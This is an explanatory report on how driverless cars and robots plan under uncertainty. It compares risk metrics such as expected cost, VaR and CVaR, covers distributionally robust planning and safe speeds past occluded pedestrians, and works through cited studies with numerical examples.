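# How autonomous machines should assess risk and adjust their caution under uncertainty

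## What caution means for a machine that acts on its own

Driverless cars, delivery robots, drones and some factory arms choose their own movements near people. None has complete information about its surroundings, so each needs a way to decide how fast to move, how much room to leave and when to stop. Roboticists call the general problem planning under uncertainty. Most methods come from probability theory and control engineering. Researchers who study human movement and judgement work on a version of the same problem.

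Suppose a driverless car with one passenger is travelling at 20 mph beside a primary school at drop-off time. It is passing a row of about a dozen stationary cars that block its sensors' view of the pavement, which engineers call occlusion. A child may be behind any of these cars, about to run across the street, though most of them have nobody behind them.

In January 2026, a driverless car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution". Answering that question requires some idea of what caution is in a machine and where in the machine to look for it.

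### From sensor readings to movement

The car on the school street works in a loop. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) return raw readings. Software combines these into an estimate of the current scene, which includes twelve stationary cars, a crossing guard 60 metres ahead, a door opening on the fourth car, and gaps between bumpers that no sensor reaches. A prediction model uses that estimate to produce possible futures. The door may swing wider, the guard may step out, and a gap may stay empty or a child may run from it. The planner compares possible movements against those futures and chooses whether to hold 20 mph, slow to 10, move away from the row of cars, or stop. The car carries out the first part of the chosen movement, then the sensors return new readings and the loop repeats.

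Real systems follow this outline fairly closely. Waymo (2024), which runs a driverless ride service, describes its software as perceiving the surroundings, predicting what road users will do and planning a route through them in real time. Waymo's later post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes a further step in which a separate onboard layer verifies the path that a learned model has generated. This is the company's own account, and it does not list the checks. Such a layer gives designers a second place to add caution, since it could reject a path that the planner had already picked.

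In *Navigating uncertainty*, a perspective paper that brings together neuroscience, robotics and research on how people deal with automation, Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026) point out that the planning problem grows exponentially with the number of road users and their possible intentions. An exact answer for a crowded crossing might take hours to compute, which is too late to be useful. Every practical planner therefore leaves out some possible futures, and the choice of which to leave out already affects how cautious the machine will be.

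### Uncertainty, risk and caution

Uncertainty is what the machine does not know about the present or future state of its surroundings. Risk combines how bad an action's possible outcomes are with how likely each one is. Caution means giving up speed, progress or convenience to lower risk.

People tend not to distinguish the three in ordinary speech, but one can be high while another is low. The car may be unable to predict whether a pigeon on the road will take off to the left or the right, but this uncertainty poses almost no risk. When a lorry is reversing steadily towards the car, its path is easy to predict, and staying put is dangerous.

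Risk also depends on what the machine does, even when its uncertainty about the scene stays the same. From the same position, a car can sense no more of the gap behind the fifth standing car at 8 mph than at 20, but passing the gap at 20 carries more risk. Slowing down can therefore lower the risk without changing the uncertainty. Steering away from the row may reduce the uncertainty by letting the sensors reach part of the way into the gap.

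### Chance, ignorance and unknown odds

Some of the car's uncertainty comes from chance. Suppose a boy is standing in plain view between two parked cars. Whether he steps out in the next second may depend on a shout from a friend, which the car's model cannot predict. Other uncertainty concerns facts that are already settled but that the car has not observed, such as whether a child is crouching behind the fifth parked car.

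The technical names are aleatoric uncertainty for chance and epistemic uncertainty for ignorance, from the Latin for the rolling of dice and the Greek for knowledge, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains. In the definitions of *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), the aleatoric part is randomness that the analyst treats as irreducible within a chosen model. The epistemic part comes from a lack of knowledge about the model, its parameters or the conditions under which it holds, and more data or better modelling could in principle shrink it. (Those definitions have the model in mind. A hidden child is ignorance about the scene, but it behaves the same way, in that a suitable observation removes it.)

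The boundary between chance and ignorance depends on the model. A coin toss normally counts as chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than a guesser could, so the uncertainty then looks like ignorance of the physics. A prediction model that tracks only positions has to treat the boy's step as chance, while one that also tracks his gaze and the angle of his shoulders may anticipate part of it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction a decision about where to stop refining. Cooke and colleagues class the variability of human behaviour as aleatoric and therefore not reducible with more data, but this holds only for a fixed set of measurements, which designers can change.

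Whether more data reduces uncertainty also depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small artificial case. All the training examples come from one place, where every outcome is a fair coin flip. In a second place, the outcome equals a hidden value that has no influence on the first place. No number of examples from the first place gives any information about the hidden value, but a single observation from the second place reveals it.

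The paper is a single-author preprint and has nothing to do with vehicles, but I think the structure carries over.

A self-driving car passing a row of parked cars near a school might be able to see whether a child is behind the fifth one if it moves half a metre away from the row. Ten thousand more recordings of drives past parked cars, all from the same lane, would improve the estimate of how often children run out near schools, but would not show whether a child is behind that car this morning.

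Young also shows that learning becomes possible when a small share of the examples comes from the second place, but the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. If a child runs out in one drive in a hundred thousand, the machine will learn almost nothing from a few thousand drives about how such children move.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the two terms with an account based on decisions, because the terms have taken on too many meanings. This seems sensible for a planner, which needs to determine whether any movement available to the car would provide the missing information before the car has to commit.

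In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to any such group. Engineers use the two words differently. A company with a large fleet may have records of thousands of passes by standing cars near schools, which gives it something like Knight's known odds. If a water main has also burst and a crossing guard is waving in both directions, there is no group of similar cases to draw on, and the probability that the software still produces is a guess.

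Knight did not think the difference always mattered. For a single decision, he argued, a person treats an estimated probability like any other. Over many decisions, errors of judgement tend to cancel to some degree. They cancel less in a fleet of cars running the same software, because the cars can all misjudge a school street in the same way on the same morning, while human drivers misjudge it in different ways.

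A machine's risk calculation can also leave out hazards the machine doesn't know about. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* uses the term ontological uncertainty for doubt about whether the variables and categories of an analysis are adequate. If the car's software represents only the objects its sensors have detected, an undetected child is missing from the calculation entirely, rather than included as an unlikely event, and refining the other probabilities will not add her.

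### Belief first, then a rule for risk

Cooke and colleagues describe action under partial information as a two-stage process. In the first stage, inference, the machine combines prior knowledge (near a school, at this hour, children appear between cars) with incoming sensor evidence to form a belief, which is a set of probabilities over possible states of the street. It then uses that belief to predict a spread of outcomes for each movement it could make. In the second stage, a rule called a risk metric reduces each spread to one number, and the planner picks the movement with the lowest number.

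The paper synthesises earlier work and reports no new experiment. Its scheme is most useful for finding the cause of a machine's behaviour. Knight had already made much the same division for people. He wrote that, from the actor's own standpoint, the many differences between individuals come down to the uncertainty a person feels and their attitude towards it.

Suppose three cars on the school street all predict that a child might run out but probably won't. The first plans for the most likely future, in which nobody appears, and holds 20 mph. The second guards against every possibility and stops short of the row. The third weighs each outcome by its probability, and whether it slows depends on how much worse its designers rated a collision than a delay. Cooke and colleagues make this point using an intersection with two human drivers, and call the three attitudes risk-seeking, risk-averse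 and risk-neutral.

Calling a car "risk-seeking" because it plans only for the most likely future is slightly inaccurate. In the usual sense, which Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* sets out, a risk-seeking agent accepts a higher chance of failure for a large enough gain. The car makes no such trade, because it discards the less likely futures before it compares its options. A car that averages over possible futures is not safe by default either. Majumdar and Pavone argue that where risk matters, there is rarely much reason to use average cost beyond mathematical convenience.

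Two cars can also behave differently under the same strict rule, one that puts heavy weight on rare and terrible outcomes. One car's map marks the school and its drop-off hours, and its belief includes people its sensors cannot detect. The other car's belief contains only detected objects. Only the first car slows, although both weigh harm in the same way.

In both comparisons, a bystander sees a careful car and a bold one but cannot tell whether the difference comes from the car's belief or its decision rule. The right repair depends on which it is. Putting more weight on collisions won't help if the car's belief leaves out the hidden child, and a better map will help little if its rule ignores unlikely events.

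The stages are less separate in practice than in theory. Designers can make a car more careful by exaggerating the uncertainty in its belief instead of choosing a stricter rule, but Cooke and colleagues warn that overestimating uncertainty makes the car drive too conservatively. The car's movement also changes what it has to predict. A child at the kerb may step out because the car has slowed, or freeze because it has not, so the car needs a separate prediction for each movement it is considering. Cooke and colleagues also hypothesise that a car could switch to a stricter rule when it becomes less confident in its predictions.

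### The forms caution takes, and their costs

Caution on the school street could take any of these forms:

- Lower speed gives the brakes more time and softens any impact. If the row is 100 metres long, passing it takes about 11 seconds at 20 mph and about 22 at 10 mph, so the price is some 11 seconds for the passenger and for everyone queuing behind.
- More distance from the standing cars leaves room for a child to appear without being in the car's path at once. On a narrow street that room comes out of the oncoming lane, perhaps at the expense of a cyclist.
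- A change of position can buy a better view into the gaps, even where it adds little clearance. The cost is a less direct path, and sometimes a movement that other drivers find hard to interpret.
- Waiting at the start of the row lets a situation resolve itself: the door closes, the boy turns back to his mother. It costs time, and it can backfire, since a pedestrian who cannot make out what the car intends may hesitate and so become harder to predict.
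- Asking brings in a human view. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. It requires staff, a connection and time. It may help with a blocked street, but an answer will come too late for a child who is already running.
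- Stopping takes away the car's own speed. It also ends progress, and a stationary car can block the street or become one more object for a child to emerge from behind. A hovering drone pays for its stop in battery charge.

Cooke and colleagues describe a hypothetical car whose rule counts only the danger and ignores these drawbacks. The car is heading for the airport and must keep a large distance from every other vehicle under worst-case assumptions. It skips one motorway exit after another because leaving would bring it too close to another vehicle, and it may finally stop because that is the only way to satisfy its rule.

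## Putting a number on risk

A risk metric is a rule that turns the spread of a movement's possible outcomes into one number. Two metrics can rank the same movements in opposite orders, even when both use the same predictions.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example simple enough to work out by hand. A car is travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), and a group of pedestrians is on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The car can hold its speed, slow gently at 1 m/s², brake hard to a stop, or hold its speed and move over 1 metre. The penalty for hitting someone is the square of the car's speed at impact.

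There is a 0.1% chance that a pedestrian enters the road whatever the car does, and a further 0.9% chance that someone waiting to cross will step out if the car slows at all. Holding speed therefore carries a 0.1% chance of a collision with a harm score of 225. Slowing gently reduces the harm score to 175 because the impact would be softer, but raises the chance of a collision to 1% because the person waiting would also step out. Braking hard and moving over both avoid a collision in every future in this small model, so their collision risk is zero under any metric.

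### Six rules for the same car

Let $Z$ be the cost, which depends on which future $\omega$ occurs, and let $P$ be probability. The most common rules are these:

- Expected cost, $\mathbb{E}[Z] = \sum_\omega P(\omega)\,Z(\omega)$, is the average cost over all futures, weighted by their probabilities.
- Worst case, $\max_\omega Z(\omega)$, is the highest cost that any possible future would bring, however unlikely that future is.
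- Mean-variance, $\mathbb{E}[Z] + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}[Z]$, adds a penalty for spread to the average cost. The designer sets the size of the penalty, $\beta$.
- Value at risk, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z > z) \le \alpha\}$, is the lowest figure that the cost has at most a probability $\alpha$ of exceeding.
- Conditional value at risk, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}\mathrm{VaR}_{1-\tau}(Z)\,d\tau$, is the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes.
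- A chance constraint, $P(Z > c) \le \alpha$, is a limit rather than a score. The planner rejects any movement whose cost has more than a probability $\alpha$ of exceeding $c$.

A chance constraint and a limit on VaR are the same test, since $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) \le c$ holds exactly when $P(Z > c) \le \alpha$.

The symbol $\alpha$ often causes confusion because papers define it differently. The formulas for VaR and CVaR used here come from *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017). The paper's text describes CVaR as the average over the upper $(1-\alpha)$ tail, but its equation averages the worst $\alpha$ share. This report follows the equation, so a smaller $\alpha$ below always means a stricter rule. Wongpiromsarn's paper uses $\alpha$ for the confidence level, so 0.999 there corresponds to 0.001 here.

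With that conversion, Wongpiromsarn's probabilities give the following collision scores. The mean-variance row is an addition, worked from the same numbers.

| Metric | Hold 15 m/s | Slow gently | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.225 | 1.75 | Hold |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 | Slow |
| Mean-variance, β = 1 | 50.8 | 304.9 | Hold |
| VaR, α = 1% | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| VaR, α = 0.1% | 0 | 175 | Hold |
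| CVaR, α = 1% | 22.5 | 175 | Hold |
| CVaR, α = 0.1% | 225 | 175 | Slow |

At α = 0.1%, VaR favors holding speed, while CVaR favors slowing down. VaR gives holding speed a score of zero because the probability of a collision is exactly 0.1%, the most the rule permits. CVaR averages the damage over the worst 0.1% of outcomes, where the slower car does less. Under CVaR, the choice switches from holding to slowing when α falls below about 0.13%.

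To decide whether a car should brake hard or move over, Wongpiromsarn ranks avoiding pedestrians above staying in lane, and staying in lane above traffic flow and passenger comfort. The car moves over if its designer tolerates a 1-metre deviation, and otherwise brakes. The model contains no oncoming traffic. This omission matters because the idea came from an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving around a person who had fallen into the road.

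### Six conditions for a sensible metric

Majumdar and Pavone wanted grounds for choosing among metrics, and they adapted them from finance, where banking regulators had already been through a similar debate. (In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines for market risk from VaR to CVaR.) They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover what the robot may cost in operation. The risk $\rho(Z)$ is the size of the deposit. This only works if costs are in money, which they state as a preliminary axiom. They then propose six more:

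1. Monotonicity: if $Z \le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$. A robot car that costs less than another in both sunshine and rain should not need a larger deposit.
2. Translation invariance: $\rho(Z + c) = \rho(Z) + c$. If a delivery robot must also pay a fixed $50 permit fee, its deposit rises by exactly $50.
3. Positive homogeneity: $\rho(bZ) = b\,\rho(Z)$ for any $b \ge 0$. Counting a drone's repair bills in cents instead of dollars multiplies the deposit by 100 and changes nothing else.
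4. Subadditivity: $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$. Two warehouse robots need no more together than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.
5. Comonotone additivity: if two costs always rise and fall together, then $\rho(Z + Z') = \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$. Two robots that slip on the same wet floors get no discount.
6. Law invariance: if $Z$ and $Z'$ have the same distribution, then $\rho(Z) = \rho(Z')$. A robot arm that costs $1 on heads and $10 on tails is as risky as one that costs $10 on heads and $1 on tails.

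A theorem from mathematical finance identifies every metric that satisfies all six. Each is a weighted average of CVaR values,

$$\rho(Z) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)\,\nu(d\alpha),$$

where the weights $\nu$ are non-negative and add up to one. Expected cost puts all its weight on α = 1, since the "worst 100%" of outcomes is simply all of them. Worst case puts all its weight at the other end, as α approaches zero. A designer could also put half the weight on α = 1 and half on α = 0.01, so that ordinary costs and the worst 1% both count.

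### Two metrics that choose badly

Mean-variance fails the monotonicity condition. Majumdar and Pavone show this by comparing two controllers across four equally likely disturbances. Controller π has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and controller π′ has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. Controller π is never worse and is sometimes better, so nobody should choose π′. Mean-variance can still favor π′ because its costs vary less.

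The costs of π have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25, so their mean-variance is 3.75 when β = 1. The costs of π′ have a mean of 2.75 and a variance of 0.6875, so their mean-variance is 3.4375. A robot that minimises mean-variance therefore picks π′, because making the best outcome worse lowered the variance by 0.5625 and raised the mean by only 0.25.

A smaller penalty doesn't fix this. With β = 0.4, the robot correctly picks π when costs are in dollars. Converting them to cents multiplies the means by 100 and the variances by 10,000, and the robot switches to π′. Of the six conditions, mean-variance satisfies law invariance and translation invariance, though Majumdar and Pavone list only law invariance. Translation invariance holds because adding a constant to the cost raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

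One example against VaR has three outcomes with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Plan A costs 1, 2 and 3 in these outcomes, and plan B costs 1, 1.99 and 10 billion. At α = 0.3, VaR is 2 for plan A and 1.99 for plan B, so a robot that minimizes VaR chooses plan B. The 10 billion has no effect because its probability of 0.2 is within the 0.3 that VaR leaves out.

CVaR at the same level is the average cost over the worst 30% of outcomes. That 30% includes the full 0.2 probability of the highest cost and 0.1 from the middle cost. For plan A, CVaR is (0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.3, or about 2.67. For plan B, it is about 6.7 billion.

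VaR satisfies every condition except subadditivity. Suppose each of two delivery robots has an independent 4% chance of causing $10,000 of damage. At α = 5%, the VaR of each robot is zero. The chance that at least one of them causes damage is 7.84%, so the VaR of the pair is $10,000. An agency using VaR would ask for no deposit if the owner registered the robots separately and for $10,000 if the owner registered them together.

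How much this counts against chance constraints depends on what the robot can hit. Majumdar and Pavone accept that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) argues more strongly for simpler rules, on the grounds that CVaR usually needs sampling or approximation, which may be too slow in real time, and isn't relevant when the aim is just to avoid collisions. This seems right for a slow robot whose contacts would all do about the same harm. It is less convincing for a road car, because a limit on the probability of a collision treats impacts at 5 mph and 30 mph as the same event.

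A limit on CVaR is also stricter than a chance constraint with the same α. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* that keeping CVaR within a limit guarantees the corresponding chance constraint, but the reverse does not hold. If the safety margin follows a bell curve, a 5% CVaR limit keeps the probability of a violation to about 2%.

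### Plans that look worse now than later

A robot normally reassesses its plan many times as it moves, and the assessments can contradict each other even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a delivery robot will learn at the next corner whether it must go by the market or the park, which are equally likely. The market route has three equally likely costs: 2, −2 and −2, where a negative cost is a saving against the budget. The park route also has three equally likely costs: 1, −1 and −1. The robot accepts a plan if its CVaR at α = 2/3 is no more than zero.

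At the corner, the robot averages the two worst of the three remaining outcomes. The average is (2 − 2)/2 = 0 by the market and (1 − 1)/2 = 0 by the park, so the robot accepts the plan either way. Before the corner, there are six equally likely outcomes. The four worst are 2, 1, −1 and −1, which average 0.25, so the robot rejects the plan. These four include the market's one bad outcome but neither of the savings that would offset it.

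Majumdar and Pavone propose that a rule for assessing risk should be time consistent. If one plan is no riskier than another in every state that can follow, and the costs until then are equal, the first plan should be rated no riskier now. A car whose rule lacks this property might refuse to enter a street even though every situation it could meet there would be acceptable under the same rule.

The remedy is to work backwards, applying a one-step metric at each stage to the scores of the stage after it:

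$$\rho_{0,N} = Z_0 + \rho_0\big(Z_1 + \rho_1(Z_2 + \dots + \rho_{N-1}(Z_N)\dots)\big).$$

In the delivery example, both routes score zero at the corner. The CVaR of two zeros is zero, so the robot now accepts the plan before the corner as well.

The drawback is that the final number is hard to interpret. The CVaR of a total cost is the average over a stated share of the worst outcomes, whereas a nested CVaR is a tail average of tail averages. Taking the worst 10% at each of two stages concentrates on roughly the worst 1% of paths, and over six stages on about one path in a million. On a long trip, a setting that looks moderate can therefore make the machine plan for nearly the worst case. Majumdar and Pavone recommend the nested form for sequences of decisions, but leave open whether a risk measure can be both consistent and easy to interpret.

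### How well the premises hold

Expressing costs in money makes the deposit easy to understand, but someone then has to assign a monetary value to both an injured child and a late passenger. Wongpiromsarn's ranking avoids this step. Under a strict ranking, however, a planner would give up any amount of comfort for the smallest reduction in collision risk. Wongpiromsarn therefore counts only the risk above a threshold, which someone must also choose.

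Subadditivity makes sense for separate robots or separable tasks, but Majumdar and Pavone doubt that it applies to low-level control. Their example is a humanoid robot with one cost for leaning and another for looking away from a target. The robot can't perform the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks would mean. They suggest that designers might drop or replace both subadditivity and comonotone additivity in such cases.

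The axioms also leave α open. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the metric from people's choices. Measured results on the effect of α vary:

- *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) compares a planner that minimises average cost with one that minimises CVaR. On a simulated benchmark called ContinuousLaserTag, the tail cost of the average-cost planner rose from 14.6 at α = 1 to 167.1 at α = 0.01. The tail cost of the CVaR planner stayed near 20 for every α of 0.5 or less, so the exact setting hardly mattered.
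- In the simulated drone swarm of *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026), survival depended on the CVaR level in no simple way, and greater aversion to risk came at the expense of efficiency.
- *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) warns that demanding zero risk at every step can leave a controller with no permissible action. Its controller admits a small, capped amount of risk and pays a penalty for using it.

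I suspect the scarcity of data is a bigger problem than any of these. The benchmark planner in the first of those papers represents its uncertainty with 200 samples, so at α = 0.01 its CVaR is the average of the worst two. The pedestrian in Wongpiromsarn's example who steps out regardless has a probability of 0.1%. About 82% of sets of 200 samples would not include that pedestrian, and the CVaR of holding speed would then be zero.

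### When the probabilities may be wrong

All of these metrics assume that the probabilities are known. *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* (2025) points out that safety guarantees may fail when the distribution of an obstacle's future positions is unknown or changes over time. A distributionally robust planner therefore requires its risk limit to hold for every distribution in a set, called an ambiguity set.

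Planners often build this set around past observations using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into another. *Distributionally Robust Adaptive Iterative Covariance Steering for Small-Body Proximity Operations* (2026), which concerns spacecraft near small bodies such as asteroids, states the requirement as

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathbb{B}_r(P)} \mathrm{CVaR}^{Q}_\alpha(Z) \le 0.$$

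Here $P$ is the assumed distribution, $\mathbb{B}_r(P)$ contains every distribution within distance $r$ of it, and $Z$ is positive when the craft is too close. The highest CVaR across these distributions has to stay within the limit.

The extra margin can be large. Suppose the loss rises by one metre for each metre a pedestrian gets closer, and the true distribution of the pedestrian's position may differ from the estimate by an average shift of up to $r$. The most harmful shift moves only the worst α share of cases, which raises CVaR by $r/\alpha$. With $r$ = 5 cm and α = 5%, the car must leave another metre.

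CVaR and distributional robustness are closely related. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that any metric satisfying their first four axioms equals the highest expected cost over some set of distributions. For CVaR at α = 0.01, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as the original does. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) proves that, in its setting, a chance constraint on collisions that must hold for every distribution in a Wasserstein set is exactly equivalent to a CVaR condition under the assumed distribution. A planner can compute this condition.

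The designer still needs a way to choose the size of the set. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) uses observed samples, and its safety margins shrink as the number of samples grows. It describes an older approach that assumes the designer already knows the mean and covariance of the disturbances. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) widens the limit as the car's perception becomes less certain, for example when the car encounters a motorcycle while its lidar is mounted at an unfamiliar height.

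In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) reduce the calculation by keeping a certified backup manoeuvre ready, so their filter only has to search for the latest safe moment to switch to it. They applied the method to systems including a racing car and a fighter jet.

A larger ambiguity set may contain only other possible positions for the people the sensors have detected, so it may still leave out the possibility of a child they missed.

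### What planners gain in safety and lose in speed

Recent comparisons of these rules come from simulation. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025) tests several of them in a scenario where a pedestrian either runs or walks slowly across the road. The car should brake for the runner but speed up slightly to pass ahead of the slow walker, because slowing would bring it to the crossing point just as the walker arrives. Each run receives a score from 0 to 100 that combines safety, progress and comfort, and the score is zero if the car is at fault in a collision.

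| Planning rule | Fast runner | Slow walker |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 59.2 | 100.0 |
| CVaR, middle setting | 68.3 | 100.0 |
| Worst case | 91.9 | 49.0 |
| No predicted collisions allowed | 74.4 | 92.8 |
| At most 10% predicted collisions | 71.3 | 100.0 |
| Expected cost with added dangerous predictions | 74.2 | 100.0 |

Planning by conditional value at risk (CVaR) did better than planning by expected cost with the runner and no worse with the walker. The worst-case planner did best with the runner but poorly with the walker, so maximum caution was itself dangerous. With other vehicles present, CVaR no longer had an advantage (79.2 overall, against 79.6 for expected cost).

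The last row is Zhao and Soatto's own method. It keeps expected cost but changes the belief by drawing eight of every ten predictions from a model biased towards collisions with the car's plan. This addresses the sampling problem, since ten unbiased predictions would miss a 1% event about nine times in ten. However, the probabilities are no longer unbiased estimates. The score fell to 62.1 when the method used only dangerous predictions.

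*RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026) studied a robot that can enter a passage safely but then finds moving obstacles closing it. The planner samples possible futures, averages the worst share of them (conditional value at risk, or CVaR), and passes its chosen command through a separate filter that checks clearance. It succeeded in all 60 runs. A version that used average risk with the same filter succeeded in 59, and a version with CVaR but no filter succeeded in 11, so most of the safety in this test came from the filter.

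Han and Zhu's full planner also needed about half a second to compute each step, and a car at 20 mph would travel nearly 5 metres in that time. Established planners still did better than theirs on a public benchmark that Han and Zhu had not designed.

In Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper, a simulated robot crosses a 12-metre square among five moving obstacles that don't make way for it. With a fixed risk level of 0.01, the robot never collided, but only 0.8% of runs succeeded because it kept running out of permissible actions. With a fixed level of 0.99, 57.5% of runs succeeded and 10.8% ended in a collision. The paper's controller starts each step with a strict level and relaxes it only until an action becomes permissible. It also keeps a larger distance from approaching obstacles. It succeeded in 91.7% of runs and collided in 5.8%. Its successful trips took 13.1 seconds on average, compared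 with 9.2 seconds at the fixed level of 0.99.

A year later, the same group made the test harder by using 20 obstacles that could suddenly veer left or right. The 2025 controller succeeded in only 52% of these runs. In *DiffCVaR*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced that controller's hand-written adjustment with a learned one that sets the risk level and safety margin for each obstacle. The collision rate fell to 2.6%, compared with 19.6% for a learned controller without the CVaR layer.

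It is unclear how much the layer slows the robot. One of the paper's comparisons gives an average trip of 14.4 seconds with the layer and 6.4 seconds without it. Another gives 6.9 seconds for what appears to be the same method, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The simulator also gave the robot the true distribution of each obstacle's movements, which no real robot would have.

The paper's formal guarantee is much weaker than its measured results because risk accumulates over the steps of a trip. If the robot may fail with probability $\beta$ at each step, the guaranteed probability of a safe trip over $K$ steps is $(1-\beta)^K$. A 14.4-second trip has 144 steps of 0.1 seconds, so keeping the total risk to 1% would require a limit of about 0.007% per step. The experiments used a total risk budget of 50% per step. Even with the paper's tighter bound, that guarantees only about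 a 10% chance of getting through one second without a collision.

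## Choosing a speed when part of the scene is hidden

A risk metric can't account for a hidden child that the planner didn't predict, so engineers often start with a rule that needs no prediction. Under this rule, the car should drive slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road that its sensors show to be clear.

Driverless cars have already had collisions involving hidden road users. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three that Waymo reported in 2023 and 2024. In San Francisco, a city bus had hidden a car at one intersection, and a delivery truck had hidden a cyclist at another. In Phoenix, an SUV in the next lane had hidden a car that was turning left. The injuries were minor, and the reports did not assign blame.

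### Stopping within the clear distance

A car's stopping distance has two parts. During the reaction time $t$, between an obstacle coming into view and the brakes taking hold, the car still moves at its original speed $v$ and covers $vt$. It then slows at a steady rate $a$. Braking takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so the car covers another $v^2/(2a)$. The total is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

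If $d$ is the length of clear road, solving for $v$ gives the highest speed that still allows a stop:

$$v_{\max} = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}.$$

Suppose the car has 10 metres of clear road and can brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry surface. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, it can travel at up to about 8.8 m/s (20 mph) and still stop in time. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the limit is about 5.3 m/s (12 mph), because the car travels 8 of the 10 metres before it starts to slow. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the limit with the 0.5-second reaction time falls from 20 mph to 16 mph.

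Doubling the clear road to 20 metres raises the quicker car's limit only to about 30 mph, since braking distance grows with the square of speed. On a lane too narrow for two cars to pass, an oncoming car also needs room to stop. If both travel at the same speed, each has half the clear distance, so 10 metres of visible road allows about 12 mph.

### People who step out from the side

The formula covers an obstacle already in the lane at the far end of the clear road. On the school street, the lane may be clear for 60 metres while the nearest hidden gap is 3 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side. If the planner treated every gap as the end of the clear road, the clear distance would fall to zero each time the car reached a gap, and the car could never pass the row.

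The planner needs to compare arrival times. Suppose a child runs out at 3 m/s and the side of the car will pass 1 metre from the parked cars. The child reaches the car's path 0.33 seconds after coming into view. At 20 mph, with a half-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 10.2 metres to stop.

If the front bumper is more than 10.2 metres from the child's path when the child appears, the car stops in time. If it is less than 3 metres away, the bumper gets past before the child arrives, although the child may still run into the side of the car. Between those distances, the car will hit a child who freezes in front of it and may hit one who keeps running. At 10 mph, this dangerous stretch shrinks from 7.2 metres to 2.2.

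The stretch disappears if the car, whenever it is too close to stop, gets past the child's line before the child does. Writing $\tau$ for the child's arrival time, this means $v\tau \ge vt + v^2/(2a)$, or

$$v \le 2a(\tau - t).$$

With 3 metres of room at the side, $\tau$ is 1 second and the car can travel at 7 m/s (16 mph). With 2 metres, the limit is 2.3 m/s (5 mph). With 1 metre, the child arrives before the car has reacted, so no speed is low enough, and the car must stay put unless it can rule out a child running at 3 m/s. Any method that lets the car pass this close therefore relies on an assumption about what hidden people will do.

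### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has proposed a formal set of such assumptions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the observation that no car can guarantee its own safety. For example, a car with vehicles on every side on a multi-lane highway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it.

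Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has a more limited aim than preventing every crash. It is based on the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. An RSS car should never cause a collision, and should compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. It must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another.

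The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum distance:

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right]_+$$

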